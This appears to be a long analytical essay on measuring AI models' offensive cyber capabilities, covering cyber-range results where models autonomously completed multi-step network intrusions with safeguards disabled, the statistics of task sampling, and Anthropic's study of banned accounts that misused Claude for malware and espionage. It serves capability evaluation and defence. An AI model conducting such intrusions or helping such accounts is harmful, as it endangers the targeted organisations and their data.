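Part of the difficulty of an attack is joining the steps together, and testing the steps separately misses this even if they are the right ones. Most older tests have this weakness. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, found that all but two of the 18 testbeds they reviewed used single machines as targets. They also observe that ATT&CK describes attackers' techniques and tools without supplying an overall strategy.

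In a test of one skill, the evaluator usually gives the model a working machine and whatever information the step requires. During a real intrusion, the model might come across a password on the third machine that opens the twentieth. It has to recognise that the password could be useful, keep track of it for hours and decide when to try it. It also has to deal with its own mistakes, such as crashing a service or locking an account. A model that is good at every separate step could still fail because it forgets what it has found or keeps returning to the same dead end, or because small failure rates add up over a long chain.

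A cyber range is a simulated network in which evaluators can watch for these problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The model must complete a 32-step attack to steal data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the model gets credit for each one it reaches. Evaluators can therefore distinguish a model that fails near the end from one that never gets started.

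In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May it had succeeded in six of ten. AISI took the April result as evidence that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI was unsure whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

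AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger.

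AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded 11 times, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Constantin reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 12 times out of 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

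This is much stronger evidence of overall offensive capability than passing a small challenge for each tactic, because the model had to choose the tactics and make them work together. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold. However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

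### Scenarios beside single-skill tasks

Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, and the company runs it alongside a set of shorter challenges. For each scenario, Irregular studies a real incident to work out what decisions the attacker made and what limited them. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes that shows what the attacker needs before each step. Engineers then create a new network in which the model can follow those routes. Some scenarios have simulated employees, who vary in how easy they are to trick and are more realistic than the victim in 3CB's phishing challenge. Some require the model to extract login details from a recorded meeting.

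Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on both kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra improved only modestly on GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the short challenges, but the success rate on long scenarios more than doubled, and Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. Many of the short challenges may have been too easy to show how much the models' technical skills differed. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on two of the three kinds were already so high that they left little room for improvement. On FrontierCyber, a harder set of tasks with real software and devices, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The larger gain on long scenarios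 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Astra had become better mainly at planning and persistence.

Comparisons between models with similar scores on short tasks are better evidence that long attacks require something short tasks don't measure. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on limited tasks. But it solved none of the scenarios, while the other three did better. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes a similar weakness in GPT-5.2-Codex, which did well on separate skills but completed none of the scenarios.

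AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a smaller difference of the same kind. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the stall alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. An evaluator could test this by giving the model that step as a separate task, with the necessary information supplied. If the model then succeeded, difficulty sustaining the long operation would be the more likely cause. Short tasks can therefore help explain a failure in a long one.

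### Tests for one extreme outcome

CatastropheBench, from the security company ZeroPath, tests a single step that could cause enormous damage. The model gets the source code of an important program and must find an unknown flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a machine remotely. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) names seven current targets, including the Firefox browser, the database PostgreSQL and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. The benchmark also includes versions of six programs from 2010 and 2015, which ZeroPath thought might be easier to attack. A program checks the finished exploit on fresh copies of the target, so a model gets no credit for a persuasive description of an attack.

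Valentine (2026), in *Introducing CatastropheBench*, calls the set a tripwire "designed to stay at zero". GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero in July 2026, even on the old software. However, Opus 5 refused in ten of its 19 runs, so its score partly reflects willingness. The set is also so small that each model had only 19 runs across all versions of the targets.

A success on this test would be alarming, but a zero is less informative. Mythos Preview had already taken over a simulated company network in April, and a criminal could do the same to a real company with stolen passwords and known flaws, without the kind of discovery CatastropheBench requires. The July scores also became dated quickly. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra could discover an unknown flaw in the latest version of a widely used open-source database and use it to run code on the server. Irregular did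 not name the database, so it is unclear whether it is one of ZeroPath's targets.

### Thin samples and moving bottlenecks

A range tests many skills but only one network. Twelve successful runs on Zero Energy are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but much weaker evidence that it could break into a hospital with old medical devices or a bank with a different kind of login system. The 3CB test samples one task per tactic, and a whole-attack test may similarly sample only one or two networks. A single range took five months of work, so no evaluator is going to build hundreds by hand. AISI treats its comparison of open and closed models on ranges as weaker evidence than its comparison on narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges.

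*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open test with several ranges, reports high variation between runs of the same system. An evaluator who ran each range only once could mistake luck for skill. Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty, but long runs are expensive to repeat.

Early failures can also hide how well a model would do at later steps. AISI's range Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. A month later, the model completed the range in three of ten attempts. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by starting some runs in the middle of an attack, as CyberPersistBench does, but those runs don't test whether the model can get that far.

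Another objection is that steps that are hard for people may be easy for AI, and vice versa. DeepMind's experts estimated costs for a person of median skill at Google. A novice might never get past a step that takes such a person half a day, so even among humans the bottleneck depends on the attacker. Among AI models, Gemini 2.0 Flash was far better at operational security than at exploiting vulnerabilities in DeepMind's 2025 test. Irregular's figures for GPT-6 Astra show the reverse, with 100% on exploitation and 52% on evasion. The challenges were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator relying on the 2025 pattern would have misjudged where the newer model was strong.

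If nobody is watching the network on a range, a model can complete the attack even if, like Astra, it is weak at evasion. *AgentCyberRange* reports that the systems it tested left warning signs when they faced defences. Evasion may now be one of the main obstacles for AI attackers, and a range without a security team does not test it. AISI says it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

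Bottlenecks also change once AI removes one of them. Suppose AI eliminated the cost of Weaponization in DeepMind's average attack. Exploitation's share of the total cost would rise from 10% to 15%, and Delivery's from 8% to 13%, although neither step had become harder. Delivery would then be above DeepMind's 10% line. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their analysis for this reason, but an evaluator who updates the tasks every year will have trouble comparing this year's model with last year's unless some old tasks stay in the test.

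Choosing a bottleneck therefore means forecasting which steps will matter when attackers have the new model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can make this forecast reliably, and that evaluators should test many capabilities as an early warning. They accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers with limited time have to set priorities. Experts can get such forecasts wrong. After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

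Testing every category equally is also a forecast, because it assumes that no category deserves extra attention. A reasonable compromise is to keep a cheap, broad set of tasks for noticing unexpected changes and spend most of the remaining money on realistic attacks. If a model suddenly improves at a step that used to hold AI attackers back, such as hiding from a security team, the evaluator can build the next cyber range around that step.

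## How many tasks a category needs

Even a cheap, broad set of tasks requires a decision about how many tasks to include in each category, and 3CB mostly includes one. Whether one is enough depends on how well a model's result on it predicts the model's results on other tasks of the same kind.

Every task requires skills besides the one in its label. Suppose an evaluator writes two Lateral Movement tasks. In one, the model reuses a stolen password to log in to a second machine. In the other, it must notice that a backup server trusts every machine in the office and write a short program to exploit this. A model might pass the first task and fail the second because it can't write the program, or just because a tool printed its output in an unusual layout. The long log in 3CB's password challenge may have been an obstacle of this sort.

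### Results from schoolchildren, marines and medical students

Educational researchers faced this problem around 1990, when several American states began replacing multiple-choice questions with practical tasks. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) compared results from three groups of schoolchildren and two groups of servicemen. Some of the children used laboratory equipment to find out which paper towel soaked up the most water. Marines set up a helicopter landing zone, installed a field telephone and performed CPR. Two or three people scored each performance.

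The researchers divided the variation in scores into parts. Some came from people who were better at everything, and some from tasks that were harder for everyone. The largest part in all five groups was the person-by-task interaction, which arises when one person outscores another on one task but scores lower on the next.

| Test takers | Share of variation from the person-by-task interaction | Coefficient for one task | Tasks needed for a coefficient of about 0.80 |
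|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means a different set of tasks would rank the same people in much the same order. Adding tasks raises it by the formula used for Murphy's barrel of tests, with the one-task coefficient in place of *r*. For the mathematics pupils, fifteen tasks give 3.15/3.94, or 0.80. The choice of scorer hardly affected the results, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained scorer might be enough. A program that checks for a hidden flag removes nearly all disagreement over scoring, but the results still depend on which tasks are chosen.

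Shavelson and colleagues also looked at tasks of a single kind, which differed less from one another. Pupils connected wires, batteries and bulbs to six "mystery boxes" to work out what was inside each. The person-by-item interaction was again the largest source of error, although here it also included random error. Six mystery boxes are probably more alike than two hacking tasks under the same ATT&CK tactic. Making the tasks more alike would raise the coefficient, but the researchers warned that it might also make them less representative of the subject.

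Medical examiners found much the same with simulated patients. A student's performance on one case typically correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with performance on another, even within the same area of medicine. With a correlation of 0.15, an examination would need about 23 cases to reach a reliability coefficient of 0.80. Examiners called this case specificity, and many of them switched from long simulations to short cases with a few important questions each, which let them fit more cases into an hour.

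Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, questioned whether differences between cases caused most of the error in scores. They analysed the results of 6,342 graduating medical students on three Canadian examinations, each with about 35 written cases followed by questions about key decisions. The interaction between students and individual questions was more than five times as large as the interaction between students and cases. About 80% of the error came from differences among questions about the same patient, so a student who answered one correctly could easily get the next one wrong.

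A threat category groups several tasks, much as a case groups several questions. If hacking tasks behaved like these questions, a second task in the same category would improve the reliability of the total score nearly as much as a task in a new category. It might also take less work, because the tester could reuse the same simulated network. Norman and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of examination time, reliability was lowest with one question per case (0.541) and highest with two or three (0.579). The gain is small, but it goes against the intuition that a tester should always spread tasks as widely as possible.

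Pass-or-fail scoring, which most hacking challenges with a flag use, makes a small number of tasks even less informative. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) reviewed the military tests, in which a task score was the proportion of steps a person completed correctly. Each Navy task had between 12 and 49 steps. Some members of the review committee had expected 10 to 15 tasks to be "woefully inadequate", and the committee thought this would probably have been true if each task had been scored pass or fail.

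### Choosing tasks at random or by judgement

The military researchers also disagreed about how to choose the tasks. A military job could include up to 800 tasks, but a six-to-eight-hour test had room for 15 to 30.

One group wanted experts to choose the tasks. They argued that a random draw of so few tasks could easily miss something essential, that Congress might reject a test that didn't look like the job, and that some tasks were too dangerous or expensive to leave to chance. The other group wanted a random draw, because only a draw with known probabilities lets a tester generalise to the whole job with a known margin of error. They also suspected that experts would choose the tasks they had supervised most recently.

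The National Research Council compared one expert selection with what a random draw would have produced. Experts had selected 22 of the 124 tasks in a Navy radioman's job. On average, 60% of radiomen had performed each selected task, compared with 36% for the job as a whole. The gap was about five standard errors, far more than chance would produce. The selected tasks were about as important as the rest and perhaps slightly less complicated. The committee thought that frequent tasks came to mind more easily, which made the selection seem more representative than it was.

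The Navy had already grouped the tasks by content so that the test would cover the whole job. When the committee accounted for this grouping, the gap was still about three standard errors. Covering every category therefore didn't prevent biased task selection within the categories. The choice of text-terminal techniques for 3CB is similar.

The committee preferred stratified random sampling, with experts defining the categories. As a compromise, it suggested that a computer could draw many random samples and discard the unrepresentative ones, and experts could then reject a few of the rest before a final random choice.

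Random sampling of techniques would be easy with ATT&CK, because MITRE lists the techniques for every tactic. A test builder could draw two or three at random from each list, write tasks for them, and report any techniques for which a task proved impossible to build. The sample would be only partly random, since the builder would still choose each task's procedure and difficulty, but readers would know how the techniques were chosen. Reporting the failures would also matter because tests tend to lose their most important parts for practical reasons, as in the committee's example of a grenade-launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can hit the target.

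### A worked example of generalizability theory

The school and military studies use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972. Shavelson (1991) explains in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* that a decision maker wants to know how a person performs in general, not at one particular moment. The theory treats a score as a sample from all the tasks, occasions and scorers that the decision maker would accept, and estimates how much each contributes to the error.

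The following variances for a hacking test are invented. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each model attempts the same tasks.

| Source of variation | Invented variance |
|---|---|
| Some models are better than others overall | 0.04 |
| Models are good at different categories | 0.02 |
| Models are good at different tasks within a category | 0.06 |

A variance of 0.04 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2, so overall scores typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points.

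*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, distinguishes the generalizability coefficient, which is used for ranking, from the dependability coefficient, which is used when the level of the score matters. Both divide the variation that the tester wants to measure by that variation plus error.

Suppose the test has one task for each of 14 categories. We treat the categories as fixed, since any other version of the test would use the same 14. Being good at certain categories is then part of what the test is supposed to measure, and only the choice of task within each category causes error. The generalizability coefficient of the total score is

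(0.04 + 0.02/14) / (0.04 + 0.02/14 + 0.06/14) ≈ 0.91.

For a single category, there is nothing to average:

(0.04 + 0.02) / (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06) = 0.50.

The same 14 results can therefore rank models well overall but badly on Exfiltration. Good and bad luck on particular tasks partly cancels out in the total, but it can't cancel out within a category because each has only one task.

With these variances, a category with *k* tasks has a coefficient of *k*/(*k* + 1). Two tasks give 0.67, four give 0.80 and nine give 0.90. The test would need 56 tasks to reach 0.80 in every category, but 14 are enough if the purpose is only to rank models by their totals.

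That conclusion depends on comparing models that differ widely in overall ability, as do the high correlations between benchmarks. Among leading models from the same month, the variance in overall ability might be 0.005 instead of 0.04. With the other numbers unchanged, the coefficient would fall to 0.60 for the total and 0.29 for a single category.

One task can also be enough. Shavelson's introduction uses made-up times for five soldiers who load, unjam and unload a revolver. The soldiers who are fast at one of these tasks are fast at the others, so the person-by-task variance is zero and a single task has a reliability of 0.99. The right number of tasks per category depends on this variance and can't be determined from the taxonomy.

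Judging a model against a fixed threshold requires more tasks than ranking does. If all the models take the same test, an unusually hard task lowers every score and leaves the ranking alone. But it can push a model below a safety threshold. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, therefore paid more attention to the standard error, the typical distance between a pupil's score and the score the pupil would get on all possible tasks. If we leave out the scorers, the square of the standard error is

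(variance in task difficulty + person-by-task variance) / number of tasks.

If the variance in difficulty among tasks in the same category is 0.08, a figure invented for this example, the standard error of the 14-task total is √((0.08 + 0.06)/14), or 0.10. A model that passes 11 tasks scores 79%, with a range of two standard errors either side running from 59% to 99%. The company that requires extra safeguards at 12 passes, or 86%, can't tell from this result whether the model's true score reaches that threshold. Linn and colleagues treated any pupil within two standard errors of the passing standard as uncertain. In our example, that would include every model that passed more than nine tasks.

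Quadrupling the test to 56 tasks would halve the standard error to 0.05. A category with one task has a standard error of 0.37, which makes its score almost useless for estimating the model's success rate. These margins are approximate and work badly near 0% and 100%. When a model fails every task, evaluators need to calculate an upper bound on its success rate instead.

### What one task per category leaves unmeasured

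The calculation above used a variance for tasks within a category. A tester with one task per category can't estimate that number.

Survey statisticians know this problem. Suppose a surveyor divides a town into 14 districts of equal size and asks one randomly chosen household in each about its income. The average of the 14 answers is a good estimate of the town's average, and probably a better one than 14 households chosen from anywhere in town would give. But the surveyor can't tell how much incomes vary within a district, because the usual estimate of variance divides by the number of observations minus one, which is zero in each district.

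A common workaround is to pair similar districts and treat the two households in each pair as if they came from the same district. This usually overstates the error, because it counts real differences between the two districts as variation within one. A hacking test could pair Collection with Exfiltration in the same way. This would give a cautious margin of error for the total score, but it wouldn't show how reliable the Exfiltration result is.

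When each category has only one task, testing more models can't separate differences between categories from differences between tasks. From many models' results on the 14 tasks, a tester could estimate a variance of 0.04 from overall differences between models and a further 0.08 from models doing well on different tasks, but couldn't divide the 0.08 between categories and tasks. A single category's result would have a coefficient of 1 if all of the 0.08 came from categories, and 0.33 if all of it came from tasks. For the total, the two extremes are 1 and 0.88. The tester can therefore safely use the total to rank these models, but has almost no basis for deciding whether to believe any of the category results.

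Running each task many times doesn't solve this problem, because it averages out the noise between runs but not the differences between tasks. Suppose that, of the 0.06 variance for tasks within a category, 0.02 is noise between runs of the same task and 0.04 is a stable difference between tasks. Ten runs of one task raise the category's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.59, and a million runs would raise it only to 0.60. Running two tasks once each raises it to 0.67.

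Testers still need repeated runs to tell noise from a stable weakness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, notes that a design with a single run "cannot compute its own noise floor". 3CB's challenges had at least ten runs in each setting. Those runs can be used to measure this noise, but not the variation among different tasks for one tactic.

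AI testers have an advantage here over the people who test pupils. In one part of the 1993 study, 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. The person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variation, but another 59% came from pupils whose better task changed between May and October. Most studies give each task only once, which mixes these two sources. A 1999 follow-up, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, re-examined the data and concluded that both contributed to what had looked like a difference between tasks alone. Sorting tasks into similar groups might therefore improve accuracy less than the researchers had hoped, because it doesn't reduce changes from one occasion to the next.

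An evaluator can restore a model and its target machine to exactly the same state and rerun a task as many times as the budget allows, whereas a pupil retested months later may have forgotten material, practised or lost interest. If a model passes a task in 19 of 20 fresh runs and fails a similar task in all 20, chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the evaluator can look for the difference between the two tasks.

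### When categories help to find a hidden ability

Evaluators often just want at least one task in the test to reveal a dangerous ability if the model has one, which is a simpler aim than estimating a score. Software testers have studied a very similar problem, how to find at least one input that makes a program fail when there are far too many inputs to try them all. They can divide the inputs into categories and try one or a few from each (partition testing), or pick inputs at random regardless of category (random testing).

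*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) explains that partition testing works perfectly only if, in every category, either all inputs make the program fail or none do. In the following example, a dangerous ability takes the place of the software fault. There are ten categories of 100 techniques each, and a test has ten tasks, each for one technique. The table gives the chance that at least one task reveals the ability.

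| What the model can do | One task per category | Ten tasks drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 techniques, one in each category | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 techniques, all in one category | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 techniques, all in one category | 50% | 40% |
| 100 techniques, one whole category | 100% | 65% |

In the second row, the task from the relevant category has a 10 in 100 chance of using a technique the model can do. Each random task has a 10 in 1,000 chance, so the chance that at least one of ten uses such a technique is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Covering every category therefore makes almost no difference. In the last row, the model can do every technique in the category, so a test that covers every category always finds the ability, while a random test misses it about a third of the time.

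Coverage never does worse than random testing in this table. This follows from a theorem by Weyuker and Jeng, which Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) restate in *Proportional sampling strategy*. If the categories are the same size and each gets the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a fault.

ATT&CK's tactics don't meet the condition about size. Defense Evasion had 44 techniques before MITRE split it, while Exfiltration had 9. Suppose a test has one task for each of these two tactics, and a model can do 11 of the 44 Defense Evasion techniques and nothing else. The test has a 25% chance of revealing this ability, while two techniques drawn at random from all 53 would have a 37% chance. If the model could instead do only 3 of the 9 Exfiltration techniques, one task per tactic would have a 33% chance and the random draw 11%. Using one task per tactic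 therefore favours finding abilities in small tactics.

Chen and colleagues recommend giving each category tests in proportion to its size. They report a proof that, under certain conditions, this is the only form of partition testing that beats random testing no matter where the faults are. Under this rule, Defense Evasion would get about five tasks for each Exfiltration task. That ratio makes sense if every technique matters equally, but an evaluator who thinks stealing data is unusually dangerous would have good reason to give Exfiltration more tasks.

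Hamlet and Taylor expected categories to help more than they did. In one series of simulations, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a fault. In an earlier study they discuss, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 categories. If sorting inputs takes a lot of work, a tester might do better to run seven more random tests instead.

Partition testing had a real advantage when its categories concentrated tests where faults were likely. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that finding a few categories with very high failure rates is more useful than building many categories that are each nearly uniform. This supports the case for concentrating evaluations on the hardest steps of an attack, provided that evaluators can predict where a new model's dangerous abilities will be.

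Hamlet and Taylor also distinguished finding faults from gaining confidence that a program works. Strange inputs are good for finding faults, but a program's success on a few of them doesn't show that it will rarely fail in ordinary use. They thought partition testing was the only way to look for rare, catastrophic failures, because testers can create a category for a particular failure they fear. An evaluator who worries about a model shutting down a power station should likewise write tasks for that rather than rely on random sampling to include it.

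### Whether tasks for the same technique are alike

So whether the tasks within a category are alike is an empirical question, and there is some evidence on it. *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested software that lets a language model look up solutions to old hacking puzzles while it works on new ones. It reports results on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench by ATT&CK technique, a narrower category than a tactic. Below are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on the seven techniques with the most challenges, among those for which the paper gives a count.

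| Technique | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for Client Execution | 36 | 6 |
| Hijack Execution Flow | 24 | 3 |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 17 | 3 |
| Unsecured Credentials | 16 | 5 |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 15 | 2 |
| Brute Force | 11 | 3 |
| Weaken Encryption | 9 | 1 |

For each of the seven techniques, the model solved some challenges and failed others, so the challenges within a technique were not alike. If a tester picked two Unsecured Credentials challenges at random, there would be a 46% chance that the model had solved one and failed the other.

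The technique labels hardly help to predict the results. Differences between the seven techniques account for about 3% of the variation in whether the model solved a challenge, compared with about 5% on average if the challenges were assigned to techniques at random. The calculation is rough because a challenge can count under more than one technique and the model solved few challenges overall. Some techniques may still be harder than others, but these data don't show it.

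More than 20 other techniques have only one challenge each, and the model solved just one of those challenges. Its failures on the rest, including Valid Accounts and Account Discovery, don't establish that it can't use those techniques. The model failed about five in six challenges overall, so most techniques with a single challenge would have shown a failure whatever its particular weaknesses.

The software around the model also affected which challenges it could solve. Shao and colleagues compared CRAKEN with two older systems, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three solved five of the 16 Unsecured Credentials challenges. For Exploit Public-Facing Application, CRAKEN solved three of 17, one older system solved one, and the other solved none. Across the whole benchmark, CRAKEN solved eight challenges that neither older system solved, and each older system solved four that the other two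 systems didn't. Luck could explain part of this. But a tester with one challenge per technique could easily have ranked the three systems differently by choosing different challenges.

A current model would solve many more of these puzzles, and its results within each category would vary less. A very weak model fails every task in a category and a very strong one passes every task, so one task is as informative as ten. A single task is least informative for a model that can do about half of what a category contains. The number of tasks a category needs therefore changes as models improve, so a finding that Exfiltration needs three, for example, would not hold permanently. The number is largest while models are acquiring the ability, which is also when a company most needs an accurate result.

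### Small tests that predict large ones

Some AI researchers have had considerable success with very small tests, which seems to contradict much of this. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. The method uses data from earlier models that answered every question. If those models usually got a group of questions right or wrong together, one question can stand in for the group.

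On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the method uses 100 questions, or fewer than two per subject, which is close to one task per category. *MINCE* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that the method's estimates differed from the full MMLU score by 0.1 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. An error of 17 points might not matter much in a public ranking, but it could put a dangerous model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. The alternative in *MINCE* uses larger subsets, and its average error on MMLU was one twelfth as large.

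Researchers can also skip entire benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. This fits the factor studies, which found that models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The other 14 benchmarks were harder to predict, so before skipping a hacking test, an evaluator would need to know whether its scores are predictable.

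These methods depend on first running models on the full benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* used about 296 models for calibration, and although *MINCE* needs only seven, they still have to take the full test. A handwritten set of 14 hacking tasks isn't drawn from a larger benchmark, so there are no full results to show that its tasks are the right ones to include. The methods also estimate the total score rather than the score in each category. A subset can be no better than the full benchmark, so if the benchmark contains only tasks that suit a text terminal, the subset will too.

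A company or government institute could still copy the approach. It might write 20 tasks for each of 14 tactics, run all 280 on several older models of different strengths, and select a few dozen that reproduce the scores from the full set. It could use the short version for routine checks during training and return to the full set before important decisions or when a new model's results looked unusual.

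A tester who can't write 280 tasks could begin by writing a second task for every tactic. Each model would then have 14 pairs of results, preferably from several runs of each task. Suppose a model passes about half of the tasks. If the category made no difference, the two results would match in about seven of the 14 pairs. If they match in 12 or 13, and other mid-strength models show the same pattern, one task per tactic may be enough. If they match in only seven or eight, the tester should stop reporting results by category until each category has more tasks.

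## Whether using more techniques makes an attacker more dangerous

With enough tasks in every category, an evaluator could estimate fairly accurately how much of ATT&CK a model has mastered. To treat that figure as a measure of danger, the evaluator must also assume that attackers who use more of the catalogue do more harm. Someone who knows fifty techniques will probably do more harm than someone who knows one, but whether the pattern holds among actual attackers is an empirical question. The largest relevant study comes from Anthropic, which can see what people try to do with its Claude models.

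### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Guru and colleagues left out accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to show which techniques the user wanted help with.

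They summarized each account's activity, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which still had 14 tactics. This gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. Together, the accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics and for 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat from the user, including clear malicious intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for tools such as Claude Code, which can carry out actions as well as suggest them. The remaining 30 points were for actual or potential impact. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, while safety classifiers and investigators judged the impact.

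Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead. Under multiplication, someone who had built working malware with Claude but had not yet attacked anyone could score zero, although defenders would want to know about them. Their additive score measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

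### Breadth and risk among the accounts

The number of techniques an account used correlated with its risk score at only 0.27. Squaring this correlation shows that about 7% of the variation in risk scores is associated with differences in the number of techniques. If both quantities roughly followed bell curves, the account with more techniques in a randomly chosen pair would have the higher risk score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

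| Feature of the account | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques | Correlation of 0.27 |
| User's technical skill | Correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score |
| Chat, programming interface or agentic coding tool | No statistically detectable difference |
| Use of AI for lateral movement | 10.5 points higher on average |

Imprecise measurement lowers a correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. To use invented figures, if the risk score had a reliability of 0.6 and the technique count 0.8, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.39. The number of techniques would still account for only about 15% of the variation in risk.

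Changes over the year also suggest that the number of techniques an attacker uses is largely unrelated to how dangerous they are. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. People also began to use AI for somewhat different things, with its use to find accounts inside a compromised network rising by 8.9% and its use for phishing falling by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

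The number of techniques an attacker used may once have been a better sign of their ability, because each technique took time to learn. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. When a model can supply the knowledge, using many techniques is weaker evidence of an attacker's own skill.

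The kind of technique an account used was more informative than the number. Two thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware, so this did little to distinguish them. Only 54 had used AI for lateral movement, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk user than lateral movement. But it made up only 0.7% of the observations, so an evaluator who weighted tasks by how often attackers use each technique would give it almost no weight.

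Lateral movement is a useful warning sign when it appears, but it can't explain most of the differences in risk among the accounts, because 93.5% of them never used AI for it. If the risk scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, using AI for lateral movement would have a correlation with risk of about 0.26, almost the same as the correlation between the number of techniques and risk. Neither measure would be enough to separate dangerous accounts from harmless ones.

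### An espionage group with an ordinary list of techniques

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they had broken into a handful.

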